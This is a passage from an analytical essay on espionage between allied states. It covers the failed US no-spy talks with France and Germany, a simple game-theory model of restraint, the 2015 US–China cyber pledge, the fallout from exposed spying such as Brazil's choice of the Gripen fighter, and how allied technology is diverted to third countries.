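The agencies' own priorities probably mattered too. After the Cold War they needed new work, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, named Robert Gates among several people who had considered making economic intelligence the CIA's main mission. In 1996 Specter and Senator Herb Kohl were promoting bills against economic espionage. Specter cited estimates of nearly $100 billion a year in losses and six million jobs lost in the decade. FBI director Louis Freeh supported legislation and said the bureau would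 assign more staff to such cases if it passed. Stories about allies helped that campaign by making the problem look new.

By 2011, official attention had moved to computer networks. The office wrote that academic estimates of annual losses, which ran from $2 billion to $400 billion, ranged "so widely as to be meaningless". This candor makes its report more credible than the speeches of 1996, but the office could still have chosen its examples to suit the policy of the time.

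Expectations can also lead officials to accept a false accusation. In January 2011, Renault managers and French politicians accused three of the carmaker's executives of selling technology to China. French investigators found no substance in the claim, which may have come from a corrupt security officer trying to create work for a friend's consulting business. The office thought earlier Chinese spying on French car companies had made people too ready to believe the accusation. American investigators who remember Pollard could make the same mistake about Israel, as the case of the engineer David Tenenbaum suggests.

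### How the Pentagon counts incidents

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at companies with classified contracts. Its 2026 report counted about 2,900 incidents among more than 22,000 reports from contractors, or about one in eight.

Contractors have to report suspicious contacts, and analysts then judge which ones were probably foreign attempts to get protected information or technology. A contact may be a network intrusion, an unexpected email asking for a price, or a stranger's questions at a trade show. Many attempts fail because an employee deletes the email. Thefts that nobody notices are not counted, so the figure probably overrepresents clumsy collectors relative to skilled ones.

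The total also depends on which contractors report. As of 2011, only 10 percent of these contractors reported anything in a given year, although the rules required it. Some did not report thefts unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. An increase in reported incidents could therefore reflect more spying or only more diligent reporting by security officers.

The figures are even less useful for judging allies because DCSA groups them by region. The Near East includes Iran as well as Israel and the Gulf states. East Asia and the Pacific combines China with Japan, South Korea and Australia, while France and Germany are grouped with Russia. If Near Eastern incidents doubled, a reader could not tell whether Iran or Israel was responsible.

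Publishing the figures by country would solve only part of the problem, because the first country investigators identify is not always the one that wants the technology. Hackers route their attacks through computers in third countries, and a buyer in Dubai may be working for Iran.

### The June 2026 reports about Israel

*Pentagon raised threat of Israeli spying on U.S. to highest level* (NBC News, June 5, 2026) cited two current American officials and a former one as saying that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had raised its counterintelligence threat level for Israel to "critical" in the preceding weeks. One of the three had seen the internal message announcing the change. The assessment reportedly included a seven-page document and a chart.

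The rating concerned Israel's ability to spy through human sources and technical means, according to AFP's *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to 'critical'* (2026). An intelligence service's abilities rarely change much in a few weeks, so the DIA was probably also reacting to something Israel had done or seemed likely to do. American officials feared that Israel was trying to learn the Trump administration's plans for the wars in the Middle East. The New York Times named Steve Witkoff, President Trump's chief negotiator, and the Pentagon officials Elbridge Colby and Michael DiMino as reported targets. The Jerusalem Post also named DiMino.

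These allegations all concern political espionage. None involves a company or a stolen design, so even if they are accurate, they do not show that Israel still collects American technology as it did in the 1980s.

Both governments denied the reports. The document was described in such detail that the officials probably did not invent it, but they may have exaggerated its importance. The denials are weak evidence because the two countries had attacked Iran together in February, and each had good reason to avoid a public quarrel whether or not the story was true.

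The timing fits Erich Schmidt-Eenboom's theory that Washington approved the leak to pressure Israel. The same week, American media reported that Trump had sworn at Prime Minister Netanyahu over the phone because Israel was threatening to bomb Beirut, which Trump feared would undermine talks with Iran. But the quarrel also gave Israel a stronger reason to find out what Trump would do next. The officials may equally have talked without permission, because they were worried about the spying or opposed the administration's policy.

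## Why agreements not to spy have failed

The United States says it has no formal agreement with any country against spying on each other. France came close to one in 2010, and Germany negotiated for most of a year after Edward Snowden's leaks, but the White House turned both down. Such an agreement would also have been hard to enforce, because allies can seldom tell whether a partner is keeping its word, and they usually value their intelligence cooperation too much to end it over a breach.

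### The French draft of 2010

Dennis Blair, the US director of national intelligence, tried to negotiate a mutual pledge with France not to spy. According to The Telegraph's *Barack Obama Overruled “No-Spying” Pact with France* (2010), he proposed a written commitment, more binding than the "gentlemen's agreement" between the United States and its English-speaking partners. France would also have gained access to a highly secure system for exchanging intelligence. President Obama rejected the pact as too risky.

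*Dispute Over France a Factor in Intelligence Rift* (Mazzetti, 2010) cites American officials who said that President Nicolas Sarkozy had believed the deal was in place and was angry to lose it. They said the episode had added to the distrust between Blair and the White House, which ended with Blair's removal in May 2010. Sarkozy's chief adviser, Claude Guéant, confirmed the talks but played down his disappointment. A French diplomatic source said that France had not asked for the deal.

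An NSA report dated March 24, 2010, published in WikiLeaks' *Espionnage Élysée* (2015), supports the American officials' version. It summarizes an exchange between the French ambassador in Washington, Pierre Vimont, and Sarkozy's diplomatic adviser, Jean-David Levitte. Sarkozy was to meet Obama a week later and intended to complain that Washington had backed away from its own proposal. Vimont and Levitte thought the talks had stalled mainly because the Americans wanted to keep spying on France.

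The NSA had therefore intercepted French officials as they prepared to argue for an end to such interceptions. The same report mentions that EADS was trying to sell tanker aircraft to the US military, a contract that Boeing also wanted. Nothing in it suggests that anyone told Boeing, but it shows how spying on diplomats can also produce commercial information. An NSA target list includes the French president's cell phone in an entry that the responsible office tagged in December 2010, so the United States was evidently still interested in his calls after the talks had ended.

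### Germany's request in 2013

Germany first obtained assurances from the United States. When the interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, visited Washington on July 12, 2013, the Americans told him that they did not conduct industrial espionage, according to a chronology in Das Parlament, the German parliament's newspaper. According to a German government statement in the Bundestag's files, the NSA also assured Germany, orally and in writing, that it did nothing to harm German interests. The agency also wrote that it had always kept its agreements with the German services. Kurt Graulich later contradicted that claim, finding that the NSA had seriously breached the 2002 Bad Aibling memorandum.

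On August 5, four senior German officials, including the heads of the foreign and domestic intelligence services, met NSA director Keith Alexander and Blair's successor, James Clapper. Merkel described the result when she testified to a parliamentary inquiry in February 2017. The transcript, the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 131. Sitzung* (2017), quotes a note that Günter Heiß, the head of the chancellery's intelligence department, sent her on August 7.

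According to the note, Alexander was willing to assure Germany that the Americans would respect German law on German soil and that the two sides would not spy on each other. He wanted Germany to promise the same. But politicians would have to decide whether to make such an agreement. Heiß welcomed the idea and suggested that Merkel phone Obama about it before the end of the week. She chose not to, because officials were already prepared to talk and she thought leaders should consider carefully when to take up a subject themselves.

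On August 12, six weeks before a general election, Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that the Americans had offered a no-spy agreement. According to DW's *US offers 'no-spy' agreement* (2013), he told a parliamentary committee that the Americans could never have made the offer unless they were obeying German law in Germany. This was poor reasoning, because a state can offer to stop something it is still doing. Two days later the government's spokesman, Steffen Seibert, went further, saying that "there will be a no-spy deal between the BND and the NSA".

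On October 17, journalists from Der Spiegel gave Seibert a copy of a document suggesting that American agencies might be monitoring one of Merkel's cell phones. She called Obama on October 23 to object and asked for a clear contractual basis for the two countries' intelligence work. The next day she repeated to reporters what she had been saying since July, that spying among friends was unacceptable.

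The American government told Chancellor Merkel that it was not monitoring and would not monitor her phone. By her account, this assurance did not cover the past. Germany's federal prosecutor later closed an investigation because he could not prove that anyone had tapped the phone.

### How the talks collapsed

On Germany's behalf, Christoph Heusgen, Merkel's foreign policy adviser, demanded that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, agree to end all US espionage on German soil. Rice refused, saying the United States had no such agreement even with its Five Eyes partners, according to a New York Times article reposted by the blog Artepolítica. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet summarizing other newspapers' reports, dates her refusal to the end of October. It also quotes a senior German official who had met her: "Susan Rice was very clear to us. The US will not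 create a precedent."

The two governments kept talking for another six months. Leyendecker and Mascolo (2014), in *The Americans Lied to Us*, reported that by mid-January the Americans would not even promise to stop spying on German officials and politicians. Around the same time, Obama's adviser Lisa Monaco told Berlin that a political agreement was impossible in the short term, but that the intelligence services should keep negotiating. On January 29 Merkel acknowledged in parliament that many people thought the attempt was doomed. "Perhaps so," she said, but she would keep arguing for an agreement.

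Merkel's spokesman conceded on April 30, 2014, just before she flew to Washington, that the effort to reach a no-spy agreement with the United States had failed. At their press conference on May 2, Obama ruled out such an agreement with any country, while Merkel spoke of "differences of opinion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014).

### Whether a deal had seemed possible

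In May 2015 the Süddeutsche Zeitung published emails from 2013 between Heusgen and Karen Donfried, who handled European affairs at the White House. The emails gave no firm indication that the White House would make a deal, according to Fox News' *German government rejects suggestions it misled public*. DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015) describes other government documents, in which Secretary of State John Kerry appeared willing to discuss an agreement "without making a concrete promise". A deputy leader of the Social Democrats, Merkel's coalition partners, accused Pofalla of saying something untrue to help win the election.

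When an interviewer asked Merkel whether she had let officials lie to the public, she replied, "Of course not." She said the talks with the Americans had made a no-spy agreement appear possible. In 2017 she also denied a Green member's suggestion that the idea had been a way to limit the political damage.

The note of August 7 partly supports her. Alexander, the head of the NSA, had raised the possibility of a mutual promise, so Pofalla did not invent it. But Alexander had left the decision to politicians, and no published document shows the White House agreeing. Pofalla could truthfully have said that the Americans were open to discussing a pact. Instead he said they had offered one, and Seibert then presented it as certain. The Bundestag inquiry's final report quotes Obama as saying it was "not quite accurate" that his government had offered an agreement and then withdrawn it.

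### What the Five Eyes have instead

In 2013, many people assumed that the Five Eyes countries had promised not to spy on one another, and that Germany could ask for the same promise. In *No "No Spy" Agreements?*, Deeks (2014) describes looking for this promise in the UKUSA agreement, the partnership's founding text, which became public in 2010. She could not find it and supposed that it was in another document or a secret implementing agreement. After Obama said in February 2014 that the United States had no such agreement with any country, she concluded that the language might not exist.

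The 1946 text does not forbid one partner from intercepting another's messages on its own, though its wording might be mistaken for a ban. It commits the parties to share what they learn from "foreign communications", and its definition of a foreign country leaves out the United States, Britain and the Commonwealth. This only keeps the partners' own messages out of the joint work.

Some understanding nevertheless exists. Deeks quotes a Canadian government paper that refers to a "long-standing convention not to target the communications of one another". An expert group appointed by Obama reported that the United States had no formal agreements of this kind, but had understandings with "a very small number of governments", based on decades of familiarity and past performance. Deeks suggests that these understandings are working arrangements with no legal force. A draft NSA directive from 2005,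 which Snowden leaked, fits this reading. It describes a common understanding that Britain and the United States will not target each other's citizens, with each reserving the right to do so when its national interest requires it.

If the expert group was right, these understandings grew out of trust the partners had already built. Signing a similar text with Germany would not have created that trust.

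### Why the White House refused

Rice objected mainly that if the United States exempted Germany, other NATO members would ask for the same treatment. The United States could have set conditions for an exemption, but it would then have had to tell some close allies that they did not meet them. France's case would have been especially awkward, since Obama had turned France down only three years earlier.

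A mutual ban would also have required the United States to give up more intelligence than Germany, because the NSA could collect far more in Germany than the BND could in America. Merkel testified that it was "absurd" to want to know other governments' negotiating positions before a summit, and that she had managed well as chancellor without knowing them. American trade officials evidently did value such intelligence, which they had received daily during the 1979 Manila conference and the 1995 car talks.

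In both 2010 and 2013, an American intelligence chief was more open to a pledge not to spy than the White House was. Blair and Alexander saw the benefits of closer cooperation with one partner, while the president also had to consider other allies and the blame he would face if an attack followed a decision to collect less.

German politics made a compromise harder. The Five Eyes' arrangements are informal and mostly secret, and Germany might have obtained something similar by asking quietly. But after Pofalla and Seibert had promised voters an agreement, and after the news about her phone, Merkel needed one she could make public.

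Neither government could have verified the other's compliance. Merkel testified that when she condemned spying among friends, she assumed the BND did not do it. She learned about the NSA's problematic selectors in March 2015 and about the BND's own that October. Since she could not tell whether her own service was spying on friends, she had little hope of checking a foreign one. Germany later extended its counterintelligence work to friendly countries, which Merkel called a "360-degree" approach. This work gives Germany some chance of detecting spying by allies without relying on their word.

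Obama restricted American spying unilaterally in January 2014, when he announced that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security purpose. Such a rule avoids most of the problems with a treaty, because the president decides who counts as a close ally and can change his mind. For the same reason, it gives allies little assurance. Obama's rule also didn't protect their ministers, officials and companies.

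### An illustrative model

A simple model from game theory shows how the temptation to spy, the chance of detection and the cost of a breakdown interact. The numbers are invented. Suppose that two states have promised not to spy on each other and decide in each period whether to keep the promise. The model uses five quantities:

- R is what a state gains per period when both keep the promise.
- T is what it gains per period by spying undetected while the other keeps the promise.
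- P is what it gains per period after the agreement has broken down.
- d, the discount factor, is how much it values the next period relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- p is the probability that the other state detects its spying in a given period.

Detection ends the agreement for good. A state that keeps the promise gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that spies gets T now. By the next period the other state has either caught it, leaving it with P from then on, or failed to catch it, in which case it can continue. The total value of spying, V, is therefore:

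V = T + d[(1 − p)V + pP/(1 − d)]

Keeping the promise is at least as good as spying when:

(T − R)(1 − d) ≤ d·p·(R − P)

The left side is the temptation to spy, and the right side is the expected loss from getting caught. The table shows how high p must be when d is 0.9.

| Case | Gain from spying (T − R) | Cost of breakdown (R − P) | Lowest p that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
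| Breakdown costs less | 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Breakdown costs very little | 2 | 0.2 | None (the formula gives 1.11) |
| The state has less to gain from spying | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |

When a breakdown would cause a large loss, a 22 percent chance of detection per period is enough to make restraint worthwhile. When the loss is only a quarter as large, the chance must be 89 percent, and interception that leaves no trace is far less likely to be detected than that. If the loss falls to 0.2, even certain detection does not deter spying. The last row could describe a country with weaker collection abilities, which gives up less by agreeing not to spy. This may be one reason Germany wanted a pact more than the United States did. Precedent would lower R for the United States, because a promise to Germany might oblige it to limit its spying on other countries too.

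Real allies are probably closer to the cases in which a breakdown in cooperation does little harm, because they rarely stop cooperating when they catch each other spying. In July 2014, after prosecutors began investigating a BND employee suspected of spying for the Americans, Merkel said that Germany benefited from working with the United States and that she wanted this to continue. A breakdown may also be becoming less harmful. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners* (2026) observes that American allies are moving toward greater autonomy in intelligence, which would leave both sides with less cooperation to lose.

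In the model, detection is unmistakable and both states know what a breach is. In practice, an ally may mistake an innocent act for spying, or catch a spy and be unable to prove who sent him.

### The 2015 pledge between the United States and China

The United States did reach a narrower agreement with a rival, China. On September 25, 2015, Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments and armed forces, or to stop recruiting company employees as spies.

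The agreement required the United States to give up little, since it already said that it did not steal for its companies. China had more to give up, but Washington had been threatening sanctions over commercial hacking in the weeks before Xi's visit. Hacking was also more likely to be detected than phone interception, because private security companies investigate many network intrusions and often publish what they find.

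The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought American countermeasures and the reorganization of China's military had contributed to it. In 2017 American intelligence agencies noted in their annual threat assessment that private experts were still seeing much less Chinese activity than before the pledge.

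The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign, which they said had continued into 2018, against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The pledge may have reduced commercial theft for two or three years, but Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. The pledge's wording makes a breach difficult to prove, because the accuser has to show that the thieves meant to help a company.

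In November 2015, the leaders of the G20 group of major economies, including the United States and its allies France, Germany, Britain and Japan, agreed that no country should use hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement has no inspections or penalties. It also does not cover political espionage, such as the reported American tapping of German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

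## What happens when an ally is caught

Allies have no enforceable agreement not to spy on each other, so fear of getting caught is the main thing that might restrain them. Exposure has led to expulsions, suspended operations and probably one lost export order worth billions of dollars. But none of the best-known affairs ended intelligence cooperation between the countries involved, and much of the harm fell on people and companies outside the agency that did the spying.

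### Germany expels the CIA station chief

In July 2014 Germany told the CIA's top officer in Berlin to leave the country, mainly because of Markus R., an office administrator at BND headquarters who had begun selling documents to the CIA in 2008. *German triple agent sentenced to eight years* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that he handed over more than 200 documents and received at least 80,000 euros. He also stole a file listing thousands of German agents abroad by their real and cover names. He told the court that nobody at the BND seemed to trust him with anything, "but the CIA was different".

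The Germans caught him partly by luck. That summer he also gave three documents to the Russian consulate in Munich, and Germany's domestic intelligence service intercepted the correspondence and set a trap. Police arrested him on July 2 on suspicion of spying for Russia, and he then told them about the Americans. He might never have faced trial if he had dealt only with the Americans. In March 2016 a Munich court sentenced him to eight years in prison for treason and betraying state secrets, according to Tuoi Tre News' *German intelligence worker sentenced for passing secrets to CIA* (2016).

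A week after the arrest, investigators searched the home and office of a defense official whom they also suspected of working for the Americans. He denied it. The same day, the United States reportedly offered Germany a partnership like that of the Five Eyes, with more shared intelligence and an understanding to limit spying. Germany declined and, the next day, ordered the station chief out, according to Just Security's *United States Stops Spying on Western Europe—for Now*. If that is right, the scandal led the United States to offer more than it had in nearly a year of negotiations.

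The expulsion was a public but limited rebuke. OSW's *The consequences of the spy scandal in Germany* (2014) points out that Germany never formally declared the officer persona non grata, and the government said it was still ready to cooperate. The expulsion had at least one precedent among allies. In 1995, France asked five Americans to leave, including the CIA's Paris station chief, Richard Holm, although John Rizzo, a former CIA lawyer quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Germany expels CIA station chief* (2014), could not recall "a friendly service" ever ejecting anyone.

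The CIA's reaction is the best evidence that exposure can change an intelligence service's behavior. According to *CIA stops spying on friendly nations in W. Europe*, a September 2014 Associated Press report published by the Washington Examiner, senior officials had secretly ordered officers in Western Europe to stop meeting sources in allied governments and recruiting new ones. The pause had lasted about two months. A former CIA official said such pauses were common after a failed operation, but "never this long or this deep".

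The CIA also moved its meetings with Middle Eastern sources out of Europe. Managers worried that European services would start watching CIA officers closely, which would have endangered work the agency considered more important than spying on Germany. The United States had issued the order itself and could reverse it at any time, and nobody has published the date when it ended.

### Brazil chooses a Swedish fighter

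Brazil and the United States have belonged to the same mutual defense treaty since the late 1940s. In 2013 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, was close to buying Boeing's F/A-18 Super Hornet, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. She had worried that the U.S. Congress would block the transfer of technology to Brazilian companies, but on May 31 Vice President Joe Biden persuaded her that it would not. Her aides expected her to announce the choice in October, during the first state visit to Washington by a Brazilian leader in nearly 20 years.

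Five weeks after Biden's visit, the press began to publish Snowden's documents about Brazil. They revealed American spying on Petrobras, the state-run oil company that Rousseff had once chaired, and on September 1 a report identified Rousseff herself as a target. She asked for an apology. Obama offered only a review of intelligence gathering, and on September 17 she canceled her visit to Washington. In October, the news about Merkel's phone strained relations further, because Brazilian officials thought Washington was more contrite toward Germany.

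On December 18 Brazil chose the Gripen, made by Saab of Sweden. DW's *Brazil to buy Swedish jets* (2013) put the order at 36 aircraft for $4.5 billion. Brazilian officials told Reuters that the spying had been the determining factor, but the defense minister, Celso Amorim, said the Gripen offered the best combination of price, technology transfer and maintenance costs. According to The Daily Dot, an American official close to the negotiations also thought anger had probably not outweighed the financial factors.

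All three accounts suited the people who gave them. Rousseff's aides wanted her party to see that she had stood up to Washington, Amorim had to defend the purchase on its merits, and an American official had reason not to blame the NSA.

The timing supports the aides' account. Rousseff almost certainly knew the Gripen's price and running costs before December, yet in May she preferred Boeing. Amorim's reasons explain why Sweden beat France, whose Rafale was by far the most expensive of the three aircraft, but not why Boeing, the favorite, lost. SLDinfo's *Brazil, the Gripen, and the Long Road to Aerospace Sovereignty* (2026) also concludes that the spying made the American aircraft "politically untenable".

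Without the leaks Boeing would probably have won, though a disagreement over money or technology could still have stopped the deal. Rousseff's predecessor had announced in 2009 that Brazil would buy the Rafale, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

Even then, the United States did not lose everything. The Foreign Policy Association pointed out that the Gripen has a General Electric engine and other major American parts. The main loser was Boeing, which had no part in the spying. One person who had pushed for its bid asked, "Was that worth $4 billion?" An intelligence agency has little reason to consider such a loss beforehand if somebody else will bear it. The case is also unusual. Defense analysts told Reuters that they struggled to think of another major contract decided on such grounds.

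### Eight affairs compared

| Affair | Conduct exposed | Immediate response | Lasting cost | Did the spying resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard, 1985 | Israel bought secrets from a US Navy analyst | Arrests; Israel promised to close LAKAM | Life sentence for Pollard; distrust, but American aid continued | Alleged; Israel denies it |
| French target list, 1993 | Plans to collect American companies' secrets | CIA warnings; Hughes left the Paris Air Show | None known for France | Reported, but without details |
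| CIA in Paris, 1995 | Attempts to learn French trade policy from officials | France asked five Americans to leave | A more cautious CIA in Europe | Yes, through NSA interception |
| Rousseff and Petrobras, 2013 | NSA interception | Canceled state visit | Boeing probably lost a $4.5 billion order | Not known |
| Merkel's phone, 2013 | Reported NSA monitoring | Call to Obama; talks on a no-spy agreement | Verizon lost a German government contract | Washington promised not to monitor her phone |
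| BND employee, 2014 | CIA bought BND documents | Prosecution; expulsion of the station chief | Eight years in prison for the employee; a pause in CIA operations | Not known |
| French presidents, 2015 | NSA interception | France summoned the American ambassador | None known | Not known |
| Austria, 2018 | BND targeted ministries and companies | Public protest and a request for an explanation | None known | Not known |

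Several answers in the last column are "not known" because outsiders usually learn that spying has resumed only when someone exposes it again. The entry for the French list relies on press reports that a classified American estimate from around 2013 placed France, along with Israel and Russia, a distant second to China in hacking for economic gain.

The Paris affair is the clearest case of an ally resuming espionage after being caught. A leaked secret report by the CIA's inspector general said that poor tactics had let the French unravel the operation. The NSA's 2002 order on the French economy sought similar information by intercepting communications, which avoids the risk of an American officer being caught meeting a source.

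### Why governments choose mild responses

Allies probably handle much of what follows a discovery in private. In 1995 the French foreign and interior ministries said they had never meant the affair to become public. A State Department spokeswoman complained that France's handling was "inconsistent with the approach that allies have taken" to such matters. Dictus (2022) quotes her in the unpublished paper *Spying on Friends and Foes* and infers that public records severely undercount spies caught working for friendly countries.

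The mildest public response is to summon the ally's ambassador to explain. Expulsion is harsher. Prosecution requires evidence and a suspect the state can arrest, so prosecutors tend to convict their own country's citizens. In 1992, for example, an American court convicted Ronald Hoffman, an American manager who had sold rocket-tracking software developed for the US Air Force to four Japanese companies, including Nissan and Mitsubishi. Nothing in Dictus's account shows that the Japanese government directed the buyers, though he treats the case as spying by an ally.

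Governments can also punish the spying country's companies or change the law. In June 2014, Germany ended contracts with Verizon, an American company that ran some of its telecommunications, and gave the work to Deutsche Telekom. In 2016, it passed a law on BND interception.

Dependence is the best-documented reason for restraint. Lawfare quotes Gerhard Schindler, then head of the BND, as saying, "We depend on the NSA, not the other way around." The CIA station chief was also Germany's main contact for American intelligence on terrorist plots and Iran's nuclear program, so expelling the officer risked harming Germany too. OSW expected the scandal to persuade Germans to spend more on their own services, and mentioned a BND technology program that would cost 300 million euros by 2020. Such spending would reduce Germany's dependence only slowly.

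A government's own spying can also weaken its protest. When President François Hollande's government summoned the American ambassador in June 2015, The Christian Science Monitor's *France upbraids US for spying on its leaders* recalled decades of French spying on allied companies. The German government had a similar problem because its foreign intelligence service, the BND, was also spying on European partners.

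Governments probably also avoid public accusations to protect their sources, though this motive is hard to document. A detailed accusation may reveal how the accuser found out, and a trial may reveal more. A government that learned of an ally's spying by reading the ally's messages would expose its own spying if it said so.

Sometimes the victim helps to contain the scandal. In 2023, leaked Pentagon documents suggested that American agencies had monitored the South Korean government's internal talks. Both governments denied it and jointly announced that the documents were largely forged, according to DW. *Spying on Allies* (Easley, 2014) found that reactions to Snowden's leaks were milder in East Asia than in Europe or Latin America, and suggested domestic politics and worries about Chinese hacking as possible reasons.

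### Research on the effects of exposure

Researchers have studied how these scandals affected public opinion and political debate. Very few have studied whether exposure reduces later spying, because the necessary records are secret.

The largest survey, Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones*, covered 48,643 people in 44 countries between March and June 2014. Majorities in nearly every country opposed American monitoring of foreign leaders. Yet a median of 65 percent had a favorable view of the United States, little changed from 2013. Confidence in Obama fell most in Germany, from 88 to 71 percent, and in Brazil, from 69 to 52 percent. The NSA had reportedly monitored the leaders of both countries, so the spying is the most likely cause, although a survey cannot rule out others.

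Steiger, Schünemann and Dimmroth (2017), in *Outrage without Consequences?*, examined 287 German government and parliamentary documents from the two years after Snowden's first leaks. They found harsh criticism but largely stable cooperation with the United States. Germany halted some sharing at Bad Aibling in May 2015 but restored it in January 2016, and Steiger and colleagues considered the interruption mostly symbolic. Because they chose the documents by searching for "cyber security" and "cyber attack", they may have missed debates about intelligence that used other words. Public documents also can't show what the two countries' intelligence services quietly stopped telling each other.

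Estimates of the commercial damage are weaker because they are predictions rather than measurements of lost sales. In 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in foreign business over three years. The foundation later judged the total damage impossible to quantify (Lever, 2015) but expected losses to "likely far exceed" the earlier figure (Fortune, 2015).

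Trade data offer only indirect evidence of how spy scandals affect exports. *Agent Orange*, a study of exports from 2006 to 2017, used annual surveys in up to 157 countries on approval of five major powers' leaders. It found that a one percent increase in approval raised exports from the leader's country by about two-thirds of a percent. A spy scandal that made a leader less popular might therefore reduce exports, but the study did not test this.

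### Does the fear of exposure deter?

Some observers think the consequences of being caught are too small to matter. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes "uninterrupted and increasing intelligence cooperation" between the United States and its allies after Snowden. Leaders may not fear their own voters much either. In a 2014 survey described in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Intelligence Coup of the Century*, 44 percent of Americans favored spying on Israel and 40 percent on South Korea.

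Others believe exposure is damaging enough to discourage spying. One contributor to a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2014) thought the political consequences of American spying on allies regularly outweighed the benefits. Former CIA officers said the Paris affair had left the agency's European division much less willing to run risky operations. An agency can lose its officers' cover and its working relations with the host service even when the affair does its country little harm.

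Each of these readings may be right about a different method. Fear of being caught seems to restrain agent recruitment, at least for a while, because someone can follow an officer to a meeting. It should restrain interception much less. The NSA's interest in French trade policy after 1995 fits this explanation, but the agency may have just continued what it was already doing.

Declassified records of operations that officials considered and rejected would be the most direct test of whether the risk of exposure deters spying on allies. If many rejections cited that risk, deterrence works, even though the operations it prevents never become scandals. Collection orders from before and after a scandal would show whether a service reduced its spying on allies or only changed its methods.

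Large leaks are also useful evidence because they include operations that the victim never discovered. If the consequences of exposure are too mild to deter anyone, such leaks should reveal many thefts of allied companies' designs to help competitors. The well-known American leaks contain no clear example. This is consistent with deterrence, but also with James Woolsey's claim that most European technology was not worth stealing. A comparable leak from the French or Israeli services would be more informative, since both countries have had stronger reasons to want their allies' technology.

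## Allied technology passed on to third countries

Technology that one ally obtains from another sometimes reaches countries outside the alliance. Japanese and Norwegian companies sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Israel sold weapons to China in the 1990s, and smugglers have recently moved American AI chips to China through Southeast Asia. In most of these cases, the seller had developed the technology itself or bought it openly. No well-known case proves that a rival received American technology stolen by an allied intelligence service.

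| Case | Source of the technology | Who passed it on | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machines, 1980s | Japanese and Norwegian | Companies breaking export rules | Convictions in Japan |
| Lavi fighter | Israeli, with American money and licensed parts | Israel, allegedly | Small aircraft contracts with China; the rest is denied |
| Patriot missile, 1992 | American, supplied on conditions | Israel, allegedly | Inspectors found no evidence |
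| Phalcon radar, 2000 | Israeli, by Israel's account | Israel, openly | Canceled before delivery |
| Harpy drone, 2004–2005 | Israeli, by Israel's account | Israel, openly | Sold in the 1990s; upgrade blocked |
| AI chips, 2025–2026 | American designs, sold commercially | Mostly private companies | Some guilty pleas; other charges pending |

### Routes out of an alliance

Onward diversion occurs when an ally's technology reaches a third country without that ally's consent. A state may buy an American missile, modify it and resell it. Its engineers may use what they learned on a joint project to design a weapon for export, so the technology can spread without any American parts being exported. A company may sell restricted goods illegally, often by lying to its own government. A rival's spies may steal the technology from a partner that guards it poorly.

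The main legal defense is an end-use promise. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a country that receives American weapons must agree not to pass them on without American consent. Goods with both civilian and military uses may need an export license, and a buyer who wants to send them on to another country may need a re-export license. Re-export licensing can also cover foreign products that contain enough American parts or depend on American technology.

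Allies' promises not to pass American technology on to third countries without permission are hard to check. A 1992 audit by Sherman Funk, the State Department's inspector general, found that American officials relied on assurances from other governments. In Israel, they could inspect shipments to private recipients only if the Israeli government agreed. The promises also do not cover technology that an ally developed entirely by itself.

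### Milling machines for Soviet shipyards

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Western countries and Japan had agreed through a committee called CoCom not to sell such equipment to the Soviet bloc, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler model.

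An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the accusation, and the Japanese government at first believed the company. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences. The US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

Nobody had stolen the technology, and neither government had knowingly approved the sale, although Norway owned one of the companies. American officials feared that better propellers would make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. The machines probably helped, but Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow, had also given the Soviets reason to reduce the noise.

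### The Lavi fighter and the Patriot missile

The accusations against Israel are different because they concern a government. In *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers* (1995), Clarke, who later cataloged Israeli espionage, argued that Israel's retransfers of American arms were generally "government sanctioned", while those from other countries usually involved a wayward company.

The United States paid over 90 percent of the development costs of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter jet that Israel canceled in 1987. According to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1989), many companies that had worked on the aircraft then tried to export more to make up for lost orders. They needed American approval to transfer any Lavi article, because virtually every component had some American content.

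China was then developing its own fighter, the F-10, now called the J-10. The US Office of Naval Intelligence later stated that China had acquired American technology through Israel "in the form of the Lavi fighter", as Lopez reported for the aviation news site Flightglobal. Israel and China denied this. When the State Department looked into the matter in the mid-1990s, its spokesman said it had found no evidence of an illegal transfer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington Investigates Reports Israel Helped China Develop Jet*. But a senior Israeli official had acknowledged selling China "some technology on aircraft" under very small contracts.

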